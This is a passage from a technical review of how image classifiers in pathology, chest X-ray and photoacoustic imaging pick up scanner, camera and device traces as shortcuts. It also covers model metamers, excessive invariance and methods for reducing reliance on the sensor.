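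De Jong and colleagues also examined the errors of a classifier that labels each patch by a vote among its nearest neighbours. Breast and colon cancer patches came from all five centres, so by chance 20% of the neighbours that voted for the wrong cancer would come from the same centre as the test patch. With Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest ones did. This is consistent with the centre causing the errors but doesn't prove it, because the neighbours that vote for the correct cancer may come from the same centre just as often.

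Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, extended this work into a benchmark called PathoROB, with 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. Its index leaves out neighbours that share both the class and the centre, or neither:

$$RI = \frac{SO}{SO + OS}.$$

*SO* counts neighbours of the same class from another centre, and *OS* counts neighbours of another class from the same centre. The ten neighbours in the table give an index of 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. The index runs from 0 to 1, and class and centre have equal influence at 0.5, so a score of 0.9 is good on this scale but would be poor on the older one.

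All 20 encoders in PathoROB had robustness deficits. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), their scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and most or all of that range is above the balance point. In the earlier test, nine out of ten encoders scored below it. The change of formula can't explain the difference, because both formulas always put the same set of neighbours on the same side of the balance point. The patches and the number of neighbours also changed, so an encoder's score depends partly on the test collection.

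Some collections are much harder than others. One part of PathoROB contains lymph nodes, with and without cancer, from five Dutch centres. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) reports an index of 0.019 for Phikon-v2 on this part. For every neighbour of the same class from another centre, there were about 52 of the other class from the same centre. Patches from the three centres with the same scanner model formed a single cluster in the encoder's features. The other two centres each had a different scanner and formed their own clusters. This suggests that the scanner mattered more than the laboratory, but staining could also have separated those two centres, because each of their scanners was used at only one centre.

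### When the hospital is readable but does no harm

A probe can identify a slide's hospital even from the features of an encoder that does well on these indices. Virchow2 was the only encoder whose neighbouring embeddings matched by cancer more than by centre. Yet in *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (2026), linear probes identified the source of a slide from Virchow2's features with 92% to almost 100% accuracy on four datasets, where guessing would give 33% to 50%. The probes show that the features encode the source, but not how many diagnoses would change because of it.

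Kömen and colleagues found diagnostic errors in classifiers built on encoders that were not robust. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that took part in the work, describes a model that confidently labelled a patch of clearly malignant tissue as normal because the patch came from a hospital the model had learned to associate with healthy tissue. The error occurred in a test, not in a patient's care. More robust encoders and corrections to the features reduced the risk of such errors but did not eliminate it.

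### One slide on several scanners

Medical centres differ in their dyes, laboratory habits and patients as well as their scanners. To isolate the scanner's effect, researchers can scan the same glass slide on several machines. The cells and stain are identical in each scan, so if the model's answer changes, the cause must be the scanner's optics, light source or software.

*Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models* (Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 encoders on 384 breast cancer slides from one Stockholm hospital, each scanned on five machines. In one test, similar to the PairCams search, the encoder was given a slide from one scanner and had to find the same slide among those from another. Between a Grundium and a Philips scanner, CONCHv1.5 succeeded 81.8% of the time and Phikon-v2 only 25.8%. Two of the five machines were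 the same scanner model, and between those two every encoder was nearly perfect. Rescanning a slide therefore causes few failures by itself, and differences between scanner models explain most of them.

Thiringer and colleagues then trained classifiers on TCGA slides to predict tumour grade and three routine biomarkers. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. AUC changed little between most scanners. But AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay the same even when a change of scanner moves scores across the cut-off usually used for a diagnosis.

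Suppose a model gives two tumours probabilities of 0.70 and 0.40 of being high-grade on one scanner, and 0.45 and 0.20 on another. The model ranks the tumours in the same order on both scanners, so its AUC is the same. With a cut-off of 0.5, however, it classifies the first tumour as high-grade only on the first scanner. The probabilities of most real models shifted systematically between scanners in this way.

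Agreement between a model's answers on scans from the five scanners ranged from about 0.4 for Phikon-v2 on one biomarker to 0.85 for CONCHv1.5 on another, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When two scans of one slide get different answers, at least one is wrong, so the disagreement is evidence that the models make diagnostic errors, not only that they encode the scanner. However, one scanner had a lower maximum magnification than the others, so its scans may have lost some detail.

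CONCH and CONCHv1.5, which trained on images with captions, were among the most robust encoders, even though vision-language encoders were usually the most sensitive with ordinary photographs. So learning from captions is probably not what makes an encoder sensitive. Neither model was among the most accurate on the medical tasks.

### Pulling scans of the same tissue together

Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, scanned 323 lung cancer specimens on six machines. Their models had to predict from the image whether a tumour had a mutation in the EGFR gene. To reduce dependence on the scanner, they placed a small network between the frozen encoder and the classifier, and trained it with an additional penalty called ScanGen:

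$$L = (1-\alpha)\,d_{\text{same}}^2 + \alpha\,\max(0,\ r - d_{\text{diff}})^2.$$

Here *d*<sub>same</sub> is the distance between the features of one specimen on two scanners, and *d*<sub>diff</sub> is the distance between the features of two specimens on one scanner. The first term pulls scans of the same specimen together, the second pushes different specimens apart until they are at least *r* apart, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Without the second term, the network could minimize the penalty by giving every slide the same features. Thiringer and colleagues saw a milder version of this in an encoder trained on ordinary photographs, which had the smallest distances between scanners only because it placed all slides close together.

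Carloni and colleagues measured scanner variation by dividing the standard deviation of each specimen's six raw scores by the absolute value of their mean, then averaging over specimens. The table gives results for 224 specimens kept out of training.

| Encoder | Scanner variation without → with ScanGen | AUC without → with ScanGen |
|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.389 → 0.121 | 0.738 → 0.768 |
| UNI | 0.401 → 0.318 | 0.733 → 0.744 |
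| Virchow | 0.443 → 0.206 | 0.744 → 0.758 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.450 → 0.414 | 0.736 → 0.770 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.324 → 0.215 | 0.821 → 0.835 |

Variation fell for all five encoders, by 8% to 69%, and accuracy did not drop. But this measure, the standard deviation divided by the mean, can fall even when the scanners' scores are no closer together. If two scanners give scores of 1 and 3, the standard deviation is 1 and the mean is 2, so the variation is 0.5. Adding 2 to both scores leaves them just as far apart but halves the variation to 0.25. Counting how many predictions changed between scanners would avoid this problem.

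The main test used the same scanners as training. When Carloni and colleagues trained with only three scanners, variation across all six still fell by 27%, so part of the benefit carried over to scanners not used in training. A varied set of training scanners worked best, and combinations that included two similar Leica models were often among the worst.

ScanGen's network serves only the task it was trained on. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* introduces SPECTRA, which fine-tunes the encoder itself, so any later task can use the result. SPECTRA trains on PLISM, a public dataset of 46 types of human tissue with 13 stains and seven scanners. The images are aligned, so the same 16,278 locations appear in all 91 combinations of stain and scanner.

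At each training step, SPECTRA takes tiles of 900 locations under two combinations of stain and scanner. For a tile from one combination, the encoder has to find the tile of the same location among the 900 from the other. These 900 candidates all have the same stain and scanner, so the encoder has to use the tissue to tell them apart. The number of parameters trained is less than 5% of the number in the encoder, and the chosen versions needed only 100 to 200 steps.

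| Test, range over seven encoders | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| PathoROB index | 0.470–0.861 | 0.836–0.909 |
| Matching a tile across scanners | 75.2–97.8% | 99.1–99.7% |
| Matching a tile across stains | 56.0–83.0% | 88.3–93.1% |

The matching tests used combinations with at least one scanner or stain that was absent from training, though the tissue locations were the same. Matching across stains was harder than matching across scanners before and after training, partly because a laboratory can't easily stain one slice 13 times, so tiles with different stains come from neighbouring slices with slightly different cells. The PathoROB gain is somewhat exaggerated because the researchers used that index to decide when to stop training. AUC on 38 separate cancer classification tasks rose for every encoder, by 0.009 to 0.038, which is better evidence that the features remained useful.

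The predicted probabilities became less reliable for four of the seven encoders. On a set of TCGA classification tasks, accuracy fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 points. The paper does not establish whether the encoders lost a shortcut or useful biological information.

Removing a shortcut should cause a drop, since TCGA links institutions to cancers. In the bird club, the classifier that ignored the camera also scored lower than the blend as long as the usual pairing held. On the part of PathoROB that takes TCGA patches and balances centres against cancers, accuracy changed by only −1.5 to +0.9 points. That makes the shortcut explanation somewhat more likely, but the tasks differ. Testing the same cancers with and without the link to institutions would settle whether the drop comes from losing a shortcut.

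### Chest X-rays and the letters beside the patient

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many groups trained networks to detect the disease in chest X-rays and reported high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed that many of these groups had taken all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negative ones from another.

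To study this, they rebuilt a typical dataset of the time, with 408 positive pictures from websites and the figures of scientific articles, and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. A second dataset took both kinds of picture from the region of Valencia in Spain, but still from separate collections. Networks trained on the first dataset did well on new pictures from it but lost half of their performance on the Spanish pictures. Networks trained on the Spanish pictures also did poorly on the first dataset.

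DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks showed it too. It also persisted when the researchers counted a Spanish picture as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so a difference in labelling is a less likely cause.

Their strongest evidence came from editing the pictures. X-rays usually carry a letter that marks the patient's left or right side, and its style differed between the sources. The researchers swapped the letters of a positive and a negative picture, leaving the lungs untouched. The network's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative picture and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect in 1,000 tries. Moving the shoulders to the top of a negative picture, where they tended to appear in positive ones,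 also raised the odds. These figures come from single examples, so they show that the network used the cues but not how often the cues decided a diagnosis.

Letters and posture reflect a hospital's routine, not its X-ray detector. The networks had learned to recognize the hospital, but the experiment doesn't show that they had learned to recognize the sensor. A later study, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, examined properties closer to camera traces. It found that COVID-19 was linked to both the sharpness and the contrast of the image in COVIDx, a popular collection that computer scientists had assembled, but to neither in three collections that medical professionals had curated.

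One of those three was BIMCV, from which DeGrave and colleagues had taken their positive Spanish pictures. A collection can therefore be free of these shortcuts and still contribute to one when someone merges it with negative pictures from elsewhere. Testing a network at another hospital does not always reveal the problem. DeGrave and colleagues found that, in both datasets, networks could recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-rays had passed from front to back or from back to front. If such a cue is correlated with the disease at both hospitals, a network that relies on it will pass the test.

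### How strong must the link be?

Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, varied the link between device and disease in steps, much as Stojnić and colleagues did with JPEG settings. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into the body and records the sound the tissue gives off as it absorbs them. The study used calf images from 295 people, about half of whom had peripheral artery disease, which narrows the arteries of the legs. The images came from two devices in the same product line.

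The devices left different noise patterns, partly because some of their sensors had broken or responded too early. Bender and colleagues corrected the pictures for these faults, but a network could still identify the device perfectly. Even from a 3 by 3 millimetre piece, with all wavelengths included, its AUC was 0.98.

They then trained disease classifiers on data with different correlations between device and disease. They measured the correlation with the phi coefficient, which for two devices and two diagnoses is Cramér's V with a sign for direction. With equal groups, a phi of 0.5 means that 75% of the patients and 25% of the healthy people were imaged with one device.

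At that strength, the classifier tended to find disease on the device that had supplied more patients, so it gave more false alarms there and missed more patients on the other device. The share of healthy people it classified correctly differed by 50 percentage points between the devices, and the share of patients it detected differed by 31 points. With no link in the training data, the gaps were 7 and 13 points, small enough to be chance. Because the sample was small, all these figures have a margin of error of roughly 30 points either way.

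The unlinked classifier still encoded the device, especially in its early layers, but its predictions showed no clear sign of depending on it. Information about the device was always available, but it became harmful only when it helped to predict the disease in training. The two devices were different versions of the same product, so identical devices might leave weaker traces.

Bias was already evident at a phi of 0.25, which corresponds to 62.5% of patients and 37.5% of healthy people on one device. Bender and colleagues warn that small studies can reach such values by chance. If 20 patients and 20 healthy people were randomly assigned to two devices, a link at least that strong would arise about 11% of the time. Splitting each group evenly between the devices would prevent this.

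## What do images that a model cannot tell apart reveal about it?

Comparing scans of one slide from different scanners shows whether a model's answer changes when it shouldn't, but not whether the model misses differences that should change its answer. A program that labels every slide "healthy" would give the same answer for every scanner. Model metamers, which are different images that a network represents almost identically, can reveal these missed differences.

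### From noise to a matching image

Suppose a picture has only four pixels in a row, and a small network computes two features from it. One is the total brightness and the other is the brightness of the left half minus that of the right half. The picture (8, 2, 1, 1) has the features 12 and 8. So does any other picture whose left pixels add up to 10 and whose right pixels add up to 2. Brightness can't be negative, so the full equivalence class is

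$$(a,\ 10-a,\ b,\ 2-b), \qquad 0 \le a \le 10, \quad 0 \le b \le 2.$$

Nobody can write out the class for a large network, so researchers search for members of it. They start from random noise and measure how far its activations *A′* are from the activations *A* of a reference picture:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{\lVert A - A' \rVert}{\lVert A \rVert}.$$

The double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers treated as an arrow. The search then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and repeats this many times without changing the network.

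| Picture | Total | Left minus right | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (8, 2, 1, 1) | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Starting noise (3, 5, 4, 6) | 18 | −2 | 0.81 |
| Metamer (4, 6, 0, 2) | 12 | 8 | 0 |

The network responds only to the sum of each half, so the search changed both pixels in a half equally, raising the left two by 1 and lowering the right two by 4. This preserved the differences within each half that were already in the noise. As a result, the brightest pixel is the first one in the reference and the second one in the metamer. No later layer could correctly name the brightest pixel in both pictures from these two features.

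Equivalence classes can only stay the same or grow from layer to layer, because each layer receives only the previous layer's output. If the next layer of the small network outputs only which half is brighter, (9, 9, 0, 0) also joins the class.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, ran the search for 24,000 steps per image. They limited the size of the steps and halved the limit every 3,000 steps, so the search made large changes first and fine corrections later. Many units in these networks output zero when their input is negative, so small changes to the pixels then don't affect them. The researchers had the search treat the units of the matched layer as if they also responded to negative inputs, so that it would still have a direction to follow.

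The match is never perfect, so a metamer had to pass two checks. Its activations had to resemble those of the reference image more closely than chance would explain, judged by three measures against a million random pairs of training images. The network also had to assign both images to the same class.

### Pictures that only the network recognises

If people ignored the same differences as a network, they would recognise all of its metamers. A metamer of a heron photo might show the bird in a different pose or light, but it would still show a heron. Metamers that people can't recognise therefore prove that the network ignores something people use.

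Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019), in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*, first ran this test on three image networks with 16 participants. People recognised the metamers from early layers but not those from the final ones. The larger 2023 experiments used 400 ImageNet photographs from 16 everyday categories, such as bird, boat and chair, and about 20 people for each comparison. Each person saw a picture for 0.3 seconds, followed by a burst of noise, and then clicked one of 16 icons. Guessing would be right 6% of the time, and people in an earlier laboratory pilot of the task identified 89% of natural photographs.

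For all ten standard networks, people were worse at recognising metamers made from deeper layers. Their accuracy was close to chance at the last layers, where many metamers looked like coloured noise. The networks still classified these metamers as they had classified the originals. People's mistakes showed no reliable pattern, so they didn't seem to consistently see a particular wrong object in the metamers.

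In the test, people name the picture rather than judge whether it looks identical to the original. A test of visual identity would be too strict, because anyone can tell a heron facing left from one facing right, but a good heron classifier should treat them alike. The naming test is easy to pass, though, so passing it is little evidence about a model. Even a network that copied its input unchanged would pass, because its only metamer is the original picture.

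Feather and colleagues tried several changes to training:

| Change | Effect on late-layer metamers |
|---|---|
| Learning without labels | Still close to unrecognisable |
| Training on pictures with altered textures, to encourage attention to shape | No improvement |
| Adding random noise to the training pictures | Little or no benefit |
| Adversarial training | Clearly easier to recognise, but still harder than natural photographs |

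Adversarial examples are pictures altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a network give a wrong answer. Adversarial training defends against them by repeatedly finding such changes and training the network to give the right answer anyway. This training also made metamers more recognisable, but among 25 adversarially trained networks, those that resisted adversarial examples best did not have significantly more recognisable metamers than the others.

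A change to the network's design also made metamers easier for people to recognise, at least those from the middle layers. Many networks shrink their internal maps by skipping values without first smoothing them, which can make fine patterns appear as coarse ones. In 2019, Feather and colleagues noticed grid patterns in early-layer metamers and suspected this was the cause. In 2023, they compared a version of AlexNet that smooths before it skips with one that imitates the first stage of visual processing in the brain. The two resisted adversarial examples equally well, but people recognised the smoothing network's metamers much more often.

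### Are the blind spots shared between networks?

Feather and colleagues showed each network's metamers to all the others to test whether every network trained on ImageNet had learned the same shortcut. If so, one network's metamers would preserve that cue, and other networks should recognise them even when people can't. The other networks mostly failed to recognise late-layer metamers from a standard ResNet50. Across 219 layers of different vision networks, other networks tended to recognise the same metamers that people did.

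This suggests that much of what a network ignores is specific to that network. It is some evidence that no single shared shortcut, such as a camera trace, explains most of the late-layer result. The evidence is limited because a second network might detect the shared cue, but the noise around it could still disrupt the network's output.

People might have blind spots of their own, which would make the networks' failure less remarkable. No one can test people for them in the same way, because generating a metamer requires full access to the system's internal responses. But adversarial training and smoothing both reduce the networks' blind spots, so a recognition system need not have them to the same degree.

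In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) used the differences between networks to make better metamers. They adjusted a noise image for ten steps to match one network, then for ten steps to match the next, and cycled through the group 4,000 times. With a group of four convolutional networks, even late-layer metamers were recognisable, whereas those made with a single network were not.

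The four-pixel example shows why this can happen. Let a second network measure the sum of the first and third pixels and the sum of the second and fourth. For the reference (8, 2, 1, 1), these are 9 and 3. The second network has misleading metamers too, such as (1, 3, 8, 0), where the third pixel is the brightest. But the only pictures that match the reference in both networks are

$$(a,\ 10-a,\ 9-a,\ a-7), \qquad 7 \le a \le 9,$$

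and the first pixel is the brightest in all of them. Each network alone confuses pictures that the pair can distinguish, much as two cameras with different sensor metamers can together separate spectra that neither separates alone.

The ensemble result therefore supports the view that the individual networks are insensitive to different things, but it doesn't show that each network is sound on its own. Architecture mattered as well. A group of standard vision transformers produced metamers that were neither natural-looking nor recognisable, while a group of adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking ones that other networks still recognised poorly.

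The recognition scores come from about 25 other networks, not from a controlled experiment with people. The averages were 48% for early layers, 55% for middle layers and 42% for late layers, while late-layer scores in most of the group's previous experiments were below 20%. The early-layer score is surprisingly low, because early layers normally preserve almost the whole picture. Perhaps the search worked less well because it had to match several networks at once.

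### How much of the noise comes from the search?

In the four-pixel example, whatever the network ignored kept its starting value. A real search also starts from noise, and nothing in it removes noise that the network doesn't respond to. Metamers therefore look noisy partly because of where the search started. The result still reflects what the network ignores, because if the network responded to the shape of a heron, the search would have to produce that shape.

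Feather and colleagues tried other search settings and other starting noise. The metamers looked somewhat different, but people still couldn't recognise them. Rewarding smooth pictures during the search made metamers from a standard AlexNet easier to recognise, though adversarial training helped more. The reward also interfered with the match, and at its strongest setting only 2 of 400 metamers for one early layer passed the checks. The researchers normally avoid such rewards because they add information about natural images that the network itself may lack.

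*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called Stretch-and-Squeeze (SnS), which searches for pictures with an evolutionary algorithm instead of calculating how each pixel affects the loss. The algorithm proposes 50 pictures at a time, keeps the best and varies them, for up to 500 rounds. The best pictures excite one output unit, such as the one for "cup", about as much as a reference picture does, while their activations at some earlier stage are as different as possible from the reference's.

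Applying SnS to a late layer produces pictures that look far more natural than late-layer metamers. The SnS pictures may show the object from another side or include several copies of it. The table gives the share of pictures that other standard networks recognised in a test with 12 categories. The layer listed is the one where metamers match the reference and where SnS pushes pictures away from it.

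| Layer | Metamers, standard network | SnS, standard network | Metamers, adversarially trained | SnS, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 99.9% | 39.7% | 99.8% | 84.3% |
| Middle | 93.9% | 47.6% | 99.7% | 72.2% |
| Late | 31.0% | 77.9% | 99.4% | 72.1% |

The trends run in opposite directions for the standard network, and 25 human participants showed the same pattern for SnS pictures, finding those from late layers easiest to recognise. For the adversarially trained network, people found SnS pictures harder to recognise the later the layer. Adversarial training therefore looks less helpful by this measure than by the metamer test.

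But the two methods test different things. A metamer has to match thousands of activations in a layer, while an SnS picture has to match only one number, approximately. In one experiment, the SnS pictures excited the target unit about a third less than the reference did, though most of them still excited it more than 99.9% of natural photographs do. Many ordinary photographs of cups excite the cup unit, so it isn't surprising that some natural-looking pictures meet this condition.

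SnS also creates its pictures with a generator, a network that turns 4,096 numbers into an image and has learned what natural images look like. Tausani and colleagues note that the generator pulls the search strongly towards natural statistics and that their pictures lack the fine patterns common in other visualisations of standard networks. The pictures could therefore look natural because of the generator, so the experiment can't show that the gradient-free search is responsible.

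Another problem with the comparison is that the standard network's late-layer metamers appear to be poor matches. Their average distance from the reference was 357, compared with 385 between two ordinary photographs of the same class. For the adversarially trained network, the corresponding distances were 8 and 239. The standard network's 31% may therefore partly reflect a failed search. A failed search is a less likely explanation for the original human experiments, where the activations usually correlated almost perfectly and the quality of the match didn't predict whether people recognised the picture.

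The search method determines which members of an equivalence class researchers see, but any well-matched image it finds belongs to the class. One well-matched, unrecognisable metamer is therefore enough to show that the network ignores something people use, even if another search finds a natural-looking member of the same class. The percentage of recognisable metamers is less reliable, because no search samples the class evenly. To find out how much the generator contributes, researchers could match the same whole layer twice, once by changing pixels freely and once through the generator.

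### Keeping the scores and changing the picture

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues avoided the search by building a network that can run backwards. It turns an image into a list of as many numbers as the image has pixel values. The classifier uses only 1,000 of them, the scores for the ImageNet classes, but the full list is enough to reconstruct the image exactly.

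The researchers combined the 1,000 scores from one picture with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network backwards. The new picture looked like the second one but received exactly the same scores as the first. They could pair almost any visible content with any set of scores this way. The network classified ordinary ImageNet pictures about as well as VGG19, a standard network, with an error rate of 29.5% compared with 28.7%. A gradient-based search gave similar, though approximate, results for a standard ResNet152.

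This is good evidence that excessive invariance is more than a side effect of searching from noise, since it was found by exact calculation and the pictures looked close to natural. But the result concerns only the final scores, which are easier to match than a whole layer. The combinations may also never occur in a photograph.

Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training objective, which rewards a network for predicting the label but not for using all the evidence. If the beak is enough to identify every heron in the training pictures, the network gains little by also using the legs. As a remedy, they add a second classifier, trained to predict the class from the ignored numbers, and train the main network to make that prediction impossible. Information about the class then has to go into the scores.

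The same incentive can produce camera shortcuts, so a network that relies too much on the camera probably also ignores too much of the scene.

Training a classifier to ignore small changes can also make it more likely to miss changes that matter. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen (2019) reports that classifiers trained to resist small changes were easier to fool with changes that alter the correct answer but not the classifier's. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) found the same conflict in leading defended models. They made small changes that some models were mathematically guaranteed to ignore, but people assigned the changed pictures to another class.

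Suppose a network is trained to give the same answer whenever a picture's pixels change by a distance of 4 or less. That limit is reasonable for most pictures, but it is too broad for a handwritten 1 that becomes a 7 at a distance of 3, because the network then has to call the 7 a 1.

These findings seem to contradict the benefit of adversarial training for metamers, but the tests cover different changes to an image. Tramèr and colleagues looked for small changes close to a real picture, where the network had been trained to keep its output stable. Metamers start from noise and can end up at any distance from a real picture. A network can therefore get better at telling a heron from noise while getting worse at detecting the short stroke that separates a 1 from a 7.

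### What can metamers show about cameras?

An ordinary metamer provides little evidence about whether a network relies on the camera. If the network cannot tell noise from a phone picture of a sparrow, it has ignored the sparrow's shape, but it may have responded to the phone's compression, feather texture or a pattern with no simple description. Its answer would be the same in each case.

Paired captures of one scene have the opposite limitation, because they reveal only excessive sensitivity. The bird club's classifiers show why both tests are necessary. Suppose the first test replaces each picture with one of the same bird from the other camera. The second replaces each original with a picture of the other species that is from the same camera and equally clear or difficult. If errors on difficult pictures are independent, the following shares of answers change.

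| Classifier | Same bird, other camera | Other species, same camera |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0% | 100% |
| Bird only | 0% | 85% |
| Bird if plain, otherwise camera | 40% | 60% |
| Camera only | 100% | 0% |
| Always "heron" | 0% | 0% |

The classifier that always answers "heron" gets a perfect score on the paired-camera test. The bird-only classifier scores below 100% in the last column because it sometimes gives the same answer for both species when the bird is hard to see.

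Measurements on real networks also suggest that the two faults are separate. Across 26 vision networks, Feather and colleagues found no significant link between how recognisable a network's metamers were and how accurate it was on ImageNet-C, a set of digitally altered pictures. A good score on altered pictures is therefore a poor guide to what else a network ignores.

Networks can also respond to differences that people barely see. Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2025) measured this in *MAME* by altering photographs along directions taken from a network's features and asking people whether they could tell the difference. People were less sensitive to changes in early-layer features than in late-layer ones. Early layers also pick up camera traces well, which may help explain why networks detect traces that people miss, but the experiment did not test cameras.

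A combined test could look for excessive invariance while holding the camera constant. With *f*(*s*, *c*) again standing for the picture that camera *c* takes of the reference scene *s*, and *F* for the network's activations at a chosen layer, the search would minimise

$$\frac{\lVert F(f(s', c)) - F(f(s, c)) \rVert}{\lVert F(f(s, c)) \rVert}$$

over scenes *s′* that have a different correct answer from *s*. For a phone picture of a heron, it would look for the sparrow that the network represents most similarly when the same phone takes the picture. A second search would use the other camera for the sparrow. The table gives invented results for three networks, with the loss measured on the final class scores.

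| What the network uses | Closest sparrow, same camera | Closest sparrow, other camera |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly the camera | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Mostly the bird | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Mostly the background | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The first network confuses the two birds only when the camera trace matches, so the trace causes much of the confusion. The third confuses them with either camera, a serious fault but one unrelated to the sensor. A paired-camera test alone would not distinguish the third network from the second. A gap between the columns would show reliance on the camera if it appeared in the final scores, but at a middle layer it would show only that the network encodes the camera there.

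None of the experiments above does this. Jacobsen and colleagues come closest, since they change the visible content while keeping the scores the same, but they don't hold a camera trace fixed. The combined test is therefore an untried proposal with some practical difficulties.

The search would have to change a simulated scene and then apply the same lens, exposure, white balance, noise level, processing and compression each time, because adjusting the pixels of the finished photograph could erase the trace or create a false one. JPEG rounding would also hinder a gradient search, because a tiny change to a pixel often leaves the compressed file unchanged and so gives no direction to follow. An evolutionary search like that of SnS would avoid this problem. If the search used an image generator, the camera simulation would have to come after the generator, which might otherwise smooth the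 trace away.

Each match would then need several checks. People should agree that one picture shows a heron and the other a sparrow, and a separate detector should find the same camera trace in both. The two pictures should also match more closely than random pairs of herons and sparrows do. Failing to find a match doesn't prove that none exists, so both searches should get the same number of attempts from the same starting scenes.

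A simpler version needs no simulation. Researchers could take a large collection in which each camera photographed both species, and look for the sparrow picture most similar to each heron picture, first among pictures from the same camera and then among equally many from the other camera. In the PairCams search, wrong candidates were more distracting when they came from the same type of camera. An existing collection may not contain the most confusing sparrow, but every picture in it would be a real photograph that carries its camera's trace.

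## How can dependence on the sensor be reduced, and what is lost?

Any method of reducing a network's dependence on the camera must preserve the information the network needs from the scene. Lens leaves the network unchanged and takes better pictures by choosing the exposure. Researchers have also altered the training pictures, corrected the features of trained encoders, trained networks on images of the same object from several instruments, and given networks their camera's parameters.

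### Altering the training pictures

Augmentation means changing training pictures at random while keeping their labels. If the same picture of a heron appears sometimes sharp and sometimes blurred, sharpness becomes a less useful clue to the species.

Stojnić and colleagues tested this with ResNet50 networks trained on ImageNet-1k. Their standard recipe included random image alterations, and leaving out any of these usually made the network more sensitive to camera traces. Adding blur made it much less sensitive to processing traces but had little effect on its sensitivity to acquisition traces. This may be because blur removes the fine detail where compression and resizing leave traces, but leaves a camera's typical colours and exposure. Combining blur with colour jitter (random shifts in hue, saturation and brightness) and conversion to greyscale reduced both kinds of sensitivity.

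The table shows the effects of this combination and of a correction layer described below. Distraction is again how far, in percentage points, matching traces can shift the answers.

| Measure | Standard recipe | Augmentation | Correction layer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for JPEG setting (chance 17%) | 37.3% | 30.7% | 31.2% | 24.7% |
| Probe for resizing (chance 33%) | 63.4% | 53.1% | 56.1% | 46.9% |
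| Probe for camera maker (chance 11%) | 23.8% | 21.4% | 19.4% | 18.9% |
| Distraction by JPEG setting | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Distraction by resizing | 4.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Distraction by camera type | 3.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Recognition of ImageNet objects | 78.2% | 77.3% | 77.2% | 76.5% |

Augmentation roughly halved the distraction, although the probes still did much better than chance. The network therefore still encoded the traces but relied on them less.

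Augmentation also raised accuracy from 34.5% to 37.7% on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions, and from 26.4% to 30.0% on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains black-and-white drawings. Stojnić and colleagues present these gains as a benefit of relying less on camera traces. But a network trained partly on greyscale pictures has practice at recognising objects without colour, which would help with drawings whether or not it relied less on camera traces. On ImageNet-C, whose digital faults most resemble camera traces, accuracy rose only from 44.2% to 45.0%.

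The augmentation lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures by 0.9 points. The loss could be larger for tasks that depend on information the augmentation removes, such as telling apart two finches that differ mainly in hue.

### Correcting a finished encoder

Many people use encoders that they can't afford to retrain. For these cases, Stojnić and colleagues freeze the encoder and add one linear layer, *f*, that transforms its features. They train *f* against a linear classifier, *h*, that predicts each picture's JPEG setting. They train *h* with *f* fixed, then *f* with *h* fixed, and repeat this cycle ten times. The only labels they need are JPEG settings, which they create by re-saving ImageNet pictures.

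The loss for *f* has three terms:

$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{L} = &-\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_i \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{f(x_i)\cdot x_i}{\tau}\right) - \frac{\beta}{N^2}\sum_{i\neq j,\ m_i=m_j} \log\!\left(1-\sigma\!\left(\frac{f(x_i)\cdot f(x_j)}{\tau}\right)\right)\\ &+ \frac{\gamma}{N}\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(u\,\|\,h(f(x_i))\big).\end{aligned}$$

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is the original feature vector of picture *i*, *m<sub>i</sub>* is its JPEG setting, *N* is the number of pictures, σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and τ is a constant. The first term keeps the new features close to the original ones. The second pushes apart pictures with the same JPEG setting. The third measures how far the classifier's prediction is from *u*, which gives every setting the same probability, so this term is lowest when the classifier can only guess. The weights α, β and γ were 40, 20 and 1.

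In an earlier example, an encoder added 0.15 to the similarity of any two pictures with the same JPEG setting. The layer can learn to shrink the part of the features that causes this increase. In tests on large vision-language, supervised and self-supervised encoders, it consistently reduced sensitivity to JPEG settings. It also reduced sensitivity to traces it had not targeted, such as resizing and camera maker. Linking JPEG settings to classes had increased sensitivity to these traces.

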